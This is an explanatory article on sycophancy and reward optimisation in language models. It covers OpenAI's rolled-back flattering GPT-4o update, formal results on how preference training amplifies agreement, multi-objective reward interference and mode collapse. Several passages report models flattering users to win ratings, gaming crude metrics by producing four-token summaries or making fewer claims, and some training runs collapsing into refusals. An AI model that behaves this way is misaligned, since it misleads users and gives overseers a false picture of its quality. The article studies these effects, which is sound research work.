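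In April, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The two explanations are compatible, because users usually give a thumbs-up before finding out whether the advice was any good. A reward based on these ratings can therefore favour replies that please at first and disappoint later.

Changes that each look harmless can together make a flattering reply score higher than a candid one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores the candid reply 1.0 higher, and three changes each add 0.4 to the flattering reply's score. The candid reply still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 after all three. A developer who tests each change on its own will see the candid reply score higher in every test.

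Reducing the candid reply's lead in reward matters even if it still scores higher, because its odds under the ideal policy depend exponentially on that lead. At β = 0.2, a lead of 1.0 multiplies the reference model's odds of the candid reply over the flattering one by about 148. A lead of 0.6 multiplies them by about 20, and a deficit of 0.2 cuts them to roughly a third.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

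Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (fixed test sets for skills such as mathematics, coding and chat) and safety tests. It also asked expert testers to talk to the model and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The offline results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its deployment tests measured it.

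The company had to weigh the testers' unease against good results. It released the model because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, while the new reward signal trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users could do well on both the test and the reward signal.

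The Decoder reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's expanded Model Spec was meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, but this written guidance did not prevent the problem. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback.

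### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI did not publish how many reward signals it used, how it weighted them, how it turned the ratings into a reward or what the primary signal measured. So "weakened" could mean that the new signals outweighed the primary one, or that OpenAI reduced the primary signal's weight when it added them. OpenAI also did not publish sycophancy scores from before and after the update.

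OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that the changes "may have played a part". The rollback can't confirm the explanation because it undid the changes to rewards, memory and data together. To show that the ratings were responsible, OpenAI would have had to train the same model without them and compare the two. Neither of its accounts describes such an experiment.

The case is good evidence that a developer can combine individually promising changes into a sycophantic model and miss the problem despite extensive testing, but much weaker evidence about which change caused it. It looks like cross-objective interference, in which training for user approval made the model less honest, but OpenAI published no honesty scores that would confirm this. Neither account mentions a loss of variety in the responses, so this is not a documented case of mode collapse.

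### When optimisation amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a formal condition for when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. They assume training reaches the ideal policy.

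Let $p$ be the share of agreeing replies under the reference model. Let $m_1$ be the average of exp(reward/β) among the agreeing replies, and $m_0$ the same average among the correcting ones. Training then changes the share of agreeing replies by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when $m_1 > m_0$, a special case of a more general covariance rule. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time and $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, training raises agreement to about 46%. If the reference model nearly always corrects the user and agrees only 1% of the time, training has little agreement to amplify, and the same rewards raise the rate to about 2%.

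Under light optimisation (a large β), agreement rises if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the reward is a weighted sum, the gap between these averages is the weighted sum of the gaps for the separate signals. Several signals that slightly favour agreement can therefore outweigh one that favours correction more strongly, as in the invented example. OpenAI could test its explanation by measuring the gap for each of its signals on prompts that contain a false belief.

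Stronger optimisation can reverse the effect of training on how often the model agrees. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 90% of correcting replies score 0 and the other 10% score 3. The agreeing replies have the higher average, and at β = 2 training makes the model agree more often. At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, the model agrees less often because the rare corrections with very high rewards now outweigh the other replies. Average rewards alone therefore can't predict the effect of strong optimisation.

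### How raters tilt the reward

The people who compare responses can bias a reward model towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that this depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one. If this average is positive and the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing replies get a higher average reward. If the fit is imperfect, the result still holds when the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error.

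The reward can favour correction even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of agreement winning are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies, because a user who holds a false belief may prefer a reply that agrees with it. ChatGPT users do both when they give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The conjecture would help explain why the new signal favoured agreement, but the researchers did not test it.

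They tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them all with three reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three model sizes.

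These figures may partly reflect style, because instructions to support the user can also produce a more encouraging or confident tone, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models also favoured correction on most prompts, so optimising against them does not necessarily make a model more sycophantic overall.

To test whether the tilt predicts behaviour, Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A separate model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

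### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the earlier example, where $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, the penalty is about 0.69β and brings agreement back down from 46% to exactly 30%. Of the policies that agree no more often than the reference model, this one is closest to what training would have produced without the penalty.

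The penalty lowers the probability of all agreeing replies by the same factor and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the correcting replies. If the original reward favours kind corrections over blunt ones, it still does so after the penalty, which is useful for a model that should be both honest and kind.

In practice, the developer would need to know which user beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably. A detector that classifies sympathy as endorsement would also penalise kind corrections, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one shared penalty, which holds average agreement at the reference model's level but lets it rise on some prompts.

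The correction also only prevents sycophancy from increasing. If the reference model is already sycophantic, it will stay that way. The models in Yang's tests were typically sycophantic before preference training. Shapira and colleagues did not try their correction on a model, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

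### Warmer and colder models since then

Making a model less flattering can lead to other complaints. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users praised its power but criticised its stiffness, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.1, aiming for 'smarter, warmer' conversations* (2025). In November, OpenAI made GPT-5.1 Instant the default model. The company's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the new model as "warmer" and says users had asked for AI that is enjoyable to talk to.

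OpenAI has kept adjusting the tone. In January 2026 it used a new system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in February it made the same model "more measured and grounded", according to OpenAI's release notes. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. In March, GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats, and in May an update made GPT-5.5 Instant more natural in everyday conversation. Users can also set the level of warmth themselves, so one default no longer has to suit everyone. But a warmer setting may still reduce accuracy, as training for warmth did in the fine-tuning experiments.

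In its Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI tries to separate warmth from agreement. Under these rules, the facts in an answer should not change with the user's opinion, and a model reviewing someone's work should be a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The rules also forbid white lies told to make someone feel better. If a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the model may express sympathy and talk about rebuilding trust, but it may not assure him that she will. An implied wish for reassurance cannot override the rule against lying, though explicit instructions can.

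The Spec also sets limits on warmth: a model may comfort a lonely user, but it should not claim a special bond or discourage contact with friends. In August 2026 OpenAI updated the Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. These rules are aims that the models may not always meet. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it.

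OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card, or safety report, for ChatGPT's August 2026 models, includes tests in which simulated users try to draw the model into unhealthy emotional reliance. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies followed the policy 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor, but OpenAI did not report the difference as statistically significant. The model also made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts.

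Neither result shows whether the model keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it without publishing the scores. The card states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. Pulipaka and colleagues independently tested whether GPT-6 Astra gives in to users' pressure, and found that it often did.

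## Nine ways of weighting three rewards

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's reward weights, so they cannot check whether different weights would have prevented the sycophantic update. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) studied the effect of weighting by training small open models on several rewards at once. They combined the rewards in nine established ways and tracked every reward throughout training.

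Their main experiment used mathematics problems, and its goals were accuracy, conciseness and clarity, not honesty, empathy and helpfulness. A simple rule scores each goal, so an unreliable judge can't explain a falling score. A response gets 1 for accuracy if its final answer matches the reference. It gets 1 for clarity if it marks its final answer and shows at least two steps, and words like "first" and "then" count as steps. It gets 1 for conciseness if it is shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

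These rules make it easy to score well with a wrong answer. A correct, clear and long response earns two points out of three, and so does a wrong one that is clear and short. As an invented example, suppose long working leads to the right answer 60% of the time and short working 40%. Clear long responses would average 1.6 points and clear short ones 2.4. The length limit also falls as the model's responses get shorter, so the pressure to be brief continues.

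The simplest of the nine methods, Linear, gives every goal the same fixed weight. Dynamic adjusts the weights during training. In the earlier paper that introduced it, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, which takes longer to learn. Lagrangian treats accuracy as the main goal and adds weight to clarity or conciseness while that goal's average score is below 0.9. Smooth Tchebycheff adds weight to goals that remain far below their best score so far.

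The other five methods (MGDA, PAMA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) use each goal's loss or gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters would improve that goal fastest. MGDA picks the weights that make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible, while Nash-MTL treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem.

### How often accuracy fell

Lu and Jiang say a goal suffers cross-objective interference if its score falls from its peak and at least one other goal improves after that peak. The fall must exceed both the usual step-to-step noise and 15% of the score's range during training.

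The researchers chose the 15% threshold after seeing some of the results, because it fell in a gap between two groups of models. Models trained for accuracy alone lost at most 11% of their accuracy range, while comparable models trained on all three goals lost between 23% and 45%. Changing the definition would somewhat change the number of affected runs, but not the difference between the two groups.

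The main comparison used MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Two were versions of Qwen2.5, one of them fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the third was the newer Qwen3. Testing the nine methods and Lu and Jiang's own, COVER, on each model took 30 runs. Interference appeared in 19 of them, 18 of which used Qwen2.5.

With every method except PAMA, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model's accuracy rose to between 0.53 and 0.58 within 200 steps, then fell by 0.10 to 0.16 and ended below where it had started. Its responses meanwhile shortened from 530 tokens (words or pieces of words) to between 90 and 340. PAMA avoided most of the damage only because it barely changed the model.

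Accuracy might have fallen simply because training went on too long, so Lu and Jiang also trained the base Qwen2.5 model on each goal separately.

| Goals rewarded | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Final conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
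| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

With accuracy as the only goal, the model finished 0.059 below its peak accuracy. With all three goals, it reached a lower peak and finished 0.141 below it, so most of the drop came from rewarding the other two goals. Conciseness is the likelier cause, since clarity rose to 0.893 even when only accuracy was rewarded. The control did not include the pairs of goals needed to settle this.

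Joint training worked by the developer's standard. The three final scores add up to 2.32 after joint training and 2.03 after training for accuracy alone. The model lost some accuracy but gained more elsewhere, a trade that equal weights reward. A developer who thinks accuracy matters more than brevity would need to give it more weight in the reward.

Lu and Jiang also checked whether the goals' gradients pointed in opposite directions, the usual test for conflicting goals. The gradients' similarity was generally zero or slightly positive, so conflict-aware gradient methods, including those for DPO, might have had little to correct.

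### Why Qwen3 mostly escaped

The contrast between the models persisted when Lu and Jiang replaced REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning method used in their main runs, with GRPO. Under GRPO, interference affected accuracy in all ten runs on the base Qwen2.5 model, nine of ten on the instruction-tuned version, and one of ten on Qwen3.

Model size did not explain the difference either. With Dynamic or Linear weighting, accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from an early peak of 0.67 to 0.51. Llama-3.1-8B started at 0.50 and fell to 0.38, and Ministral-8B started at 0.74 and fell to 0.51. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on one set of problems and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another.

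Qwen3-8B also became more concise, but its responses shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650, while those of the other large models shrank to about 100. One possible explanation is that Qwen3 could cut padding without cutting the working it needed. The experiments don't establish this or identify which part of Qwen3's earlier training protected it.

Interference also depended on the task. With the same three rewards, the base Qwen2.5 model showed it on MATH-500 but not on the easier GSM8K problems, where accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 and ended at 0.85. Easier problems may need less working, which would allow shorter answers.

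A test on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts, also showed no interference, but it could hardly have shown any for harmlessness, because the toxic-language classifier already gave the model 0.999 before training. The test measured helpfulness only by word count, capped at 120 words.

The choice of method made a larger difference on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a required format. The helpfulness score was again a capped word count. Tchebycheff shortened responses to one token, and PAMA lengthened them to the maximum. MGDA and FAMO raised the word count to its cap, but their instruction-following scores ended at 0.54 and 0.49, compared with 0.69 for Linear. Only Linear, Dynamic and COVER kept all three scores above 0.69, so a more elaborate weighting method is not necessarily safer than equal weights.

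### Summaries of about four tokens

The most extreme case came from XSum, a collection of news articles with short reference summaries. Lu and Jiang trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model for coverage, faithfulness and conciseness. Their faithfulness score measured the share of the summary's words that also appeared, in the same order, in the reference summary, and did not check the summary against the article. Coverage measured the share of the reference's words that the summary reproduced.

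Under equal weights, faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794 while coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, then fell sharply again around step 100 as the summaries shrank to roughly four tokens. Faithfulness made its second large gain at about the same time.

An invented example shows why such a short summary can score well. Suppose the reference is "A man has been charged with murder after a woman was found dead at a house in Leeds." A sensible summary might be "Police have charged a man over the death of a woman in Leeds." Six of its 13 words match the reference in order, so it scores 0.46 for faithfulness and 0.33 for coverage. The fragment "A man" scores 1.00 for faithfulness and 0.11 for coverage. Its total is 1.11, compared with 0.79 for the sensible summary, before adding the reward for brevity.

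The model became safer on this measure by saying almost nothing. A fragment has few words that can fail to match, just as a bland reply has few claims that can be wrong. The result is partly due to the crude score, but better measures of truth can create the same incentive.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check each claim in a long answer. The main reward was 1 if every claim had support and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-claim answer is fully correct 35% of the time and a five-claim answer 59%, so a model can raise its expected reward by making fewer claims. On questions about supplied documents, one model's share of fully correct answers rose from 47% to 82%, while its average number of claims fell from 8.5 to 4.5.

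That model did improve, since the share of its claims that were correct also rose, from 84% to 93%. But its answers got thinner even though the reward already included a small penalty for thin answers. In one training run, Wang and colleagues also saw false answers drop sharply within 40 steps, before correct answers became much more common, as the model learned to hold back faster than it learned to answer correctly.

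Amatya, Setty and colleagues reproduced five published training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) and found more severe collapses. FAITH, which was designed for short questions, shrank long answers to a single word. KnowRL gives a point for declining to answer and takes one away for a wrong answer. Every KnowRL run that used the released learning rate or skipped an initial fine-tuning stage collapsed into refusals.

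Rewarding longer answers can cause the opposite problem. A third method, FactGRPO, favours answers with more supported claims, and 36% of its biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang derive a rule for which goals will rise and which will fall at a given moment in training. Take one prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the current probability of response $y$ and $s(y)$ its combined score. An idealised training step picks the new distribution $q$ that maximises

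$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[s] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

This is the usual average score minus a KL penalty, with the current policy in place of the fixed reference model and 1/η in place of β, where η is the step size. The best new distribution again multiplies each probability by an exponential of the score, then rescales:

$$p^{+}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{\eta s}]}$$

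For a small step, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1 + \eta s$, and the denominator is close to $1 + \eta \bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average combined score. Dividing one by the other gives

$$p^{+}(y) \approx p(y)\,\bigl[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\bigr]$$

Responses that score above average therefore gain probability, and the rest lose it. To find the effect on one goal, multiply each change in probability by that goal's reward $r_m(y)$ and add up the results:

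$$\Delta \bar{r}_m \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\, r_m(y)\,(s(y) - \bar{s}) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

The covariance is positive if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on goal $m$, and negative if they tend to score badly on it. The score on goal $m$ rises when the covariance is positive and falls when it is negative, at least for a small enough step. With many prompts, the rule uses the covariance averaged across them. Lu and Jiang show that the rule also holds for algorithms such as GRPO that limit the size of each update, provided the limit doesn't remove too much of the gradient.

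### Which goal falls first for the discouraged user

If the combined score in the example of the discouraged user is the plain average of honesty, empathy and helpfulness, its probability-weighted mean across the four kinds of reply is 0.547. The last column shows how the approximation changes each reply's share when η = 1.

| Reply | Current share | Combined score | Change in percentage points |
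|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10% | 0.667 | +1.2 |
| Flattering | 30% | 0.467 | −2.4 |
| Bland | 59.9% | 0.567 | +1.2 |
| Kind and candid | 0.1% | 0.867 | +0.03 |

The flattering reply loses probability, nearly all of it to the blunt and bland replies. The covariances with the combined score are about +0.016 for honesty, −0.012 for empathy and +0.007 for helpfulness, so empathy falls first. It falls because the flattering reply has the most empathy and a poor combined score, even though nothing in the reward penalises empathy.

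The signs can change as the policy changes. If the ideal steps continue, average empathy falls from 0.65 to about 0.48, then recovers once about 13% of replies are kind and candid. But if training never samples the kind and candid reply, the blunt reply comes to dominate and empathy keeps falling towards 0.2.

Extra weight on empathy doesn't solve this. With honesty and helpfulness each at a weight of 1, empathy starts to rise only if its weight exceeds about 1.88, but helpfulness starts to fall once that weight exceeds 1.86. No shift of probability among the three common replies raises all three averages, so until the model produces the kind and candid reply more often, new weights can only change which goal it does worse on.

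With a weighted sum, a goal's covariance with the combined score splits into one part for each goal:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the weight on goal $j$. The part that comes from the goal itself is its weight times its variance, so a goal whose scores hardly vary has little influence, whatever its nominal share. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) calculates the effect for a method that combines scores while a model generates text, without further training. Honesty scores varied much less than helpfulness or harmlessness scores, so with equal weights and no correction for spread, honesty would have only 8.9% of the influence. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar bias towards high-variance rewards in GRPO. GDPO also addresses differences in scale, by normalising each reward separately.

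### When the law gives no warning

The covariances in Lu and Jiang's training logs were usually large while a goal improved and small once it levelled off. For accuracy on GSM8K, the covariance averaged 0.057 while accuracy rose and 0.009 afterwards.

Two of the goals declined even though their average covariance was positive: coverage on XSum and the pass rate on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Under equal weights, the share of MBPP programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. The covariance was hardly ever negative for either goal, so a developer watching for a negative sign would have had almost no warning.

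The idealised step leaves out several things that could explain these declines. It changes the probability of each response separately, while real training adjusts parameters that all responses share. A habit of brevity learned on one prompt can therefore spread to another where it does harm. The derivation also omits terms in η², which matter for larger steps, and training estimates the covariance from a limited sample of responses. For coverage, the average covariance was only 0.0004, so even a small neglected effect could have outweighed it.

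The correlation between two goals before training is also an unreliable guide to how they will change together during training. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) tested this. Tsoi and Dönmez took one response per prompt from a model, scored the responses on two goals and calculated the correlation between the scores. They then trained the model on both goals with a multi-objective form of DPO. On HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.98 and improved together at every weight. On UltraFeedback, which has ratings by GPT-4, helpfulness and honesty had a correlation of 0.85, but honesty scores fell at every weight.

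Part of that fall came from long, repetitive output. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new responses from the same UltraFeedback models with repetition control, scores on both goals rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The correlation between the goals also differs from the covariance in the law, which measures whether their scores rise and fall together across different responses to the same prompt. The correlation is calculated across responses to different prompts, so it could be strong just because some prompts are easier than others.

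### What the convergence analysis adds

The covariance law describes one step and doesn't explain why the same training succeeds on Qwen3 and fails on Qwen2.5. For that, Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If $V$ is the average combined score and $V^*$ its highest possible value, the condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla V\|^2 \geq \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

for some positive number μ. The left side measures the size of the gradient. If the condition holds, the gradient can be small only when the score is already close to its maximum, so training can't stall at a poor solution.

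Lu and Jiang derive a value of μ that depends on the model. It is larger when the model already gives the best response a high probability, when that response has a high score, and when the gradients from its individual tokens reinforce one another. Even with the same rewards, the learning signal for the best response may therefore be too weak in a model that almost never produces it.

However, the guarantee applies to very little of real training. Even under the most favourable values, the formula gives a positive μ for a 1,000-token response only if the model already produces that exact text about 6% of the time. Almost no long response is that likely before training. A positive μ would also guarantee progress only on the combined score, which can rise while performance on one of the goals falls.

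The analysis is therefore a plausible account of why models differ, but it has not been confirmed as the explanation for the gap between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Lu and Jiang say some of the terms require too much computation for modern language models, and they treat the theorem mainly as an explanatory framework. They also tried a less computationally demanding way to make the token gradients agree, but it did not bring the gains they wanted.

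### Raising the weight of a goal that falls behind

COVER uses the covariance law to adjust the weights during training. The developer sets a target covariance for each goal. After every step, COVER measures the covariance between each goal's reward and the advantage that drove the update, and smooths it over recent steps. If the smoothed value $\bar{c}_m$ is below the target $c_m^*$, the goal's weight increases:

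$$\lambda_m \leftarrow \lambda_m \exp\bigl(0.05\,\max(0,\ c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)\bigr)$$

The factor 0.05 is the learning rate Lu and Jiang used. A goal that meets its target keeps its weight, though its share of the total shrinks if the other weights grow. The method needs no separate gradient for each goal, so it adds little computation.

COVER worked best on the gradual decline in MBPP. It raised the weight on passing tests at every step, from 50% to 63% of the total. The pass rate still fell, but by 0.090 instead of 0.141. The tradeoff was a final conciseness score of 0.720 instead of 0.864.

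COVER's default targets did not help the base Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500, where its final accuracy was 0.353, compared with 0.359 under equal weights. A much higher accuracy target raised accuracy to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859 and responses grew from 116 to 189 tokens. Accuracy had 74% of the total weight by the end of that run, so much of the benefit may come simply from giving accuracy more weight.

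Results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were less stable. A moderate target raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but the next higher target gave only 0.28. Repeated runs varied widely, by about 0.2 for the equal-weight baseline, so a developer would have to find a suitable target for each model by trial and error.

COVER failed on the XSum summaries because it adjusted the weights too slowly. It raised the weight on coverage at every step, yet coverage ended at 0.053, about the same as under equal weights, and faithfulness ended lower, at 0.737. A goal that misses its target by 0.05 gains only about 0.25% in weight per step, or 28% over 100 steps. Coverage's share of the weight had reached 35% by step 10 and 40% by step 100, when the two collapses happened, and it reached 68% only at the end.

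Faster adjustment might have prevented the first collapse, but it would be less useful once nearly all the summaries were fragments, because a weight can favour a fuller summary only if the model still produces one. The February 2026 version of the paper presented an almost identical method, then called CTWA, as an effective remedy for interference. In the revised version, Lu and Jiang limit the claim to gradual declines and write that reversing a collapse "likely requires more than reweighting".

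## Why the training objective favours one kind of response

Lu and Jiang adjusted the weights on the rewards, but the KL penalty and the reference model also help determine the ideal policy, the one that scores best on the whole objective. That policy can be narrow even if the weights are sensible and training works perfectly.

### The policy that training aims for

For the usual objective, reward with a KL penalty, the ideal policy is

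$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

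The policy affects only the second term. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

Training therefore pulls the model towards a fixed target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, examine the shape of that target by comparing two responses, which makes $Z$ cancel:

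$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model gives two responses the same probability, the objective favours the one with the higher reward by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, that response becomes about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The factor depends heavily on β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values for preference training between 0.01 and 0.1. For the same gap, the factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.01 and 2.7 at β = 0.1. The scale of the rewards matters just as much, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

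If two responses have the same reward, the last term is zero and their odds are the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in mathematics training, where every correct answer typically earns 1. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the ideal policy does too. In the example of the discouraged user, doubling the weight on empathy gave the flattering and bland replies the same total. The bland reply would then be only about twice as common as the flattering one at every β, even though the bland reply is much more honest.

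### The discouraged user at two values of β

The table applies the formula to the four replies, with the plain average of honesty, empathy and helpfulness as the reward. The last column is for the case where training never samples the kind and candid reply.

| Reply | Reference model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.02, best reply never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10% | 27% | 0.5% | 96% |
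| Flattering | 30% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Bland | 59.9% | 60% | under 0.1% | 4% |
| Kind and candid | 0.1% | 2% | 99.5% | 0% |
| *Average empathy* | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

At β = 0.1 the model loses empathy but not variety. Two replies drawn at random are of the same kind 44% of the time, compared with 46% under the reference model. At β = 0.02 the model has collapsed onto one kind of reply, yet it scores far better on all three goals than before. Collapsing onto one kind of reply is therefore not harmful in itself, although it may make the model harder to steer when a user wants something else.

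Which reply is most common also depends on β. Two replies are equally likely when the difference in their rewards equals β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this condition in a simulation with two good outcomes, one more likely under the reference model and the other better rewarded. They predicted that the better-rewarded outcome would overtake the other at β ≈ 0.132, and it did so between 0.15 and 0.10.

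For the discouraged user, the bland reply is the most common when β is above about 0.056, the blunt reply between 0.056 and 0.043, and the kind and candid reply below that. As β decreases, average empathy falls and then recovers, as it did when the ideal training steps continued. Stopping partway could leave the model less empathetic than it was before training, even though the same reward would eventually have made it kinder.

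But the formula assumes that training accounts for every possible reply. A real algorithm learns only from the replies it samples, and a group of eight contains the kind and candid reply only 0.8% of the time. If training never samples that reply, the blunt reply ends up with about 96% of the probability. The same reward and the same β can therefore produce either a kind model or a blunt one, depending on which replies are sampled.

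### Why common replies get a head start

Even when training does sample a rare reply, it may learn from it slowly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that simply maximises the average reward, with no KL penalty. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and advantage $a_i$, they show that the log-odds between two outcomes change at the rate

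$$p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Training therefore multiplies each outcome's learning signal by its current probability. In the example, the kind and candid reply starts with 2.7 times the advantage of the blunt one, but it is a hundred times rarer, so the push towards the blunt reply is 37 times as strong. If two good replies tie and some others are worse, the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other. This is consistent with the finding that tied replies keep their odds, because that finding describes where training with a KL penalty would end, while Sinha and colleagues describe the path training takes without one.

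According to *PRISM* (2026), the problem reinforces itself, because once a model has narrowed, repeated samples "revisit the same trajectories", which makes rare but stronger outputs harder to discover. *SAGE*, a method presented at the ICML conference in 2026, keeps the KL penalty but tries to encourage exploration by changing the reference distribution, using signals such as the model's uncertainty while reasoning.

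Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the sampled group. Each outcome's probability then settles in proportion to its reward. On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. For the discouraged user, this rule would give the kind and candid reply a probability of 34% and the flattering reply 18%. A developer who wants honesty would probably prefer a model that concentrates on fewer kinds of reply, because the corrected one would still flatter.

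### Whether a different penalty would help

Some researchers blame the form of the penalty. The usual penalty, reverse KL, is averaged over the trained policy's own responses, so the penalty for dropping a response that the reference model sometimes gives is small. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that this is why GRPO reinforces the first good solution it finds. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use other penalties that keep comparing the model with the initial policy, and their models did better on mathematics and database queries, with one attempt and with several.

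Forward KL, the main alternative, averages over the reference model's responses instead. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it can also have a narrow target. In the example, the target under a forward KL penalty with β = 0.02 would still put about 94% of the probability on the kind and candid reply. These findings are compatible, because a penalty can preserve variety during training, when exploration depends on it, even if its target is narrow.

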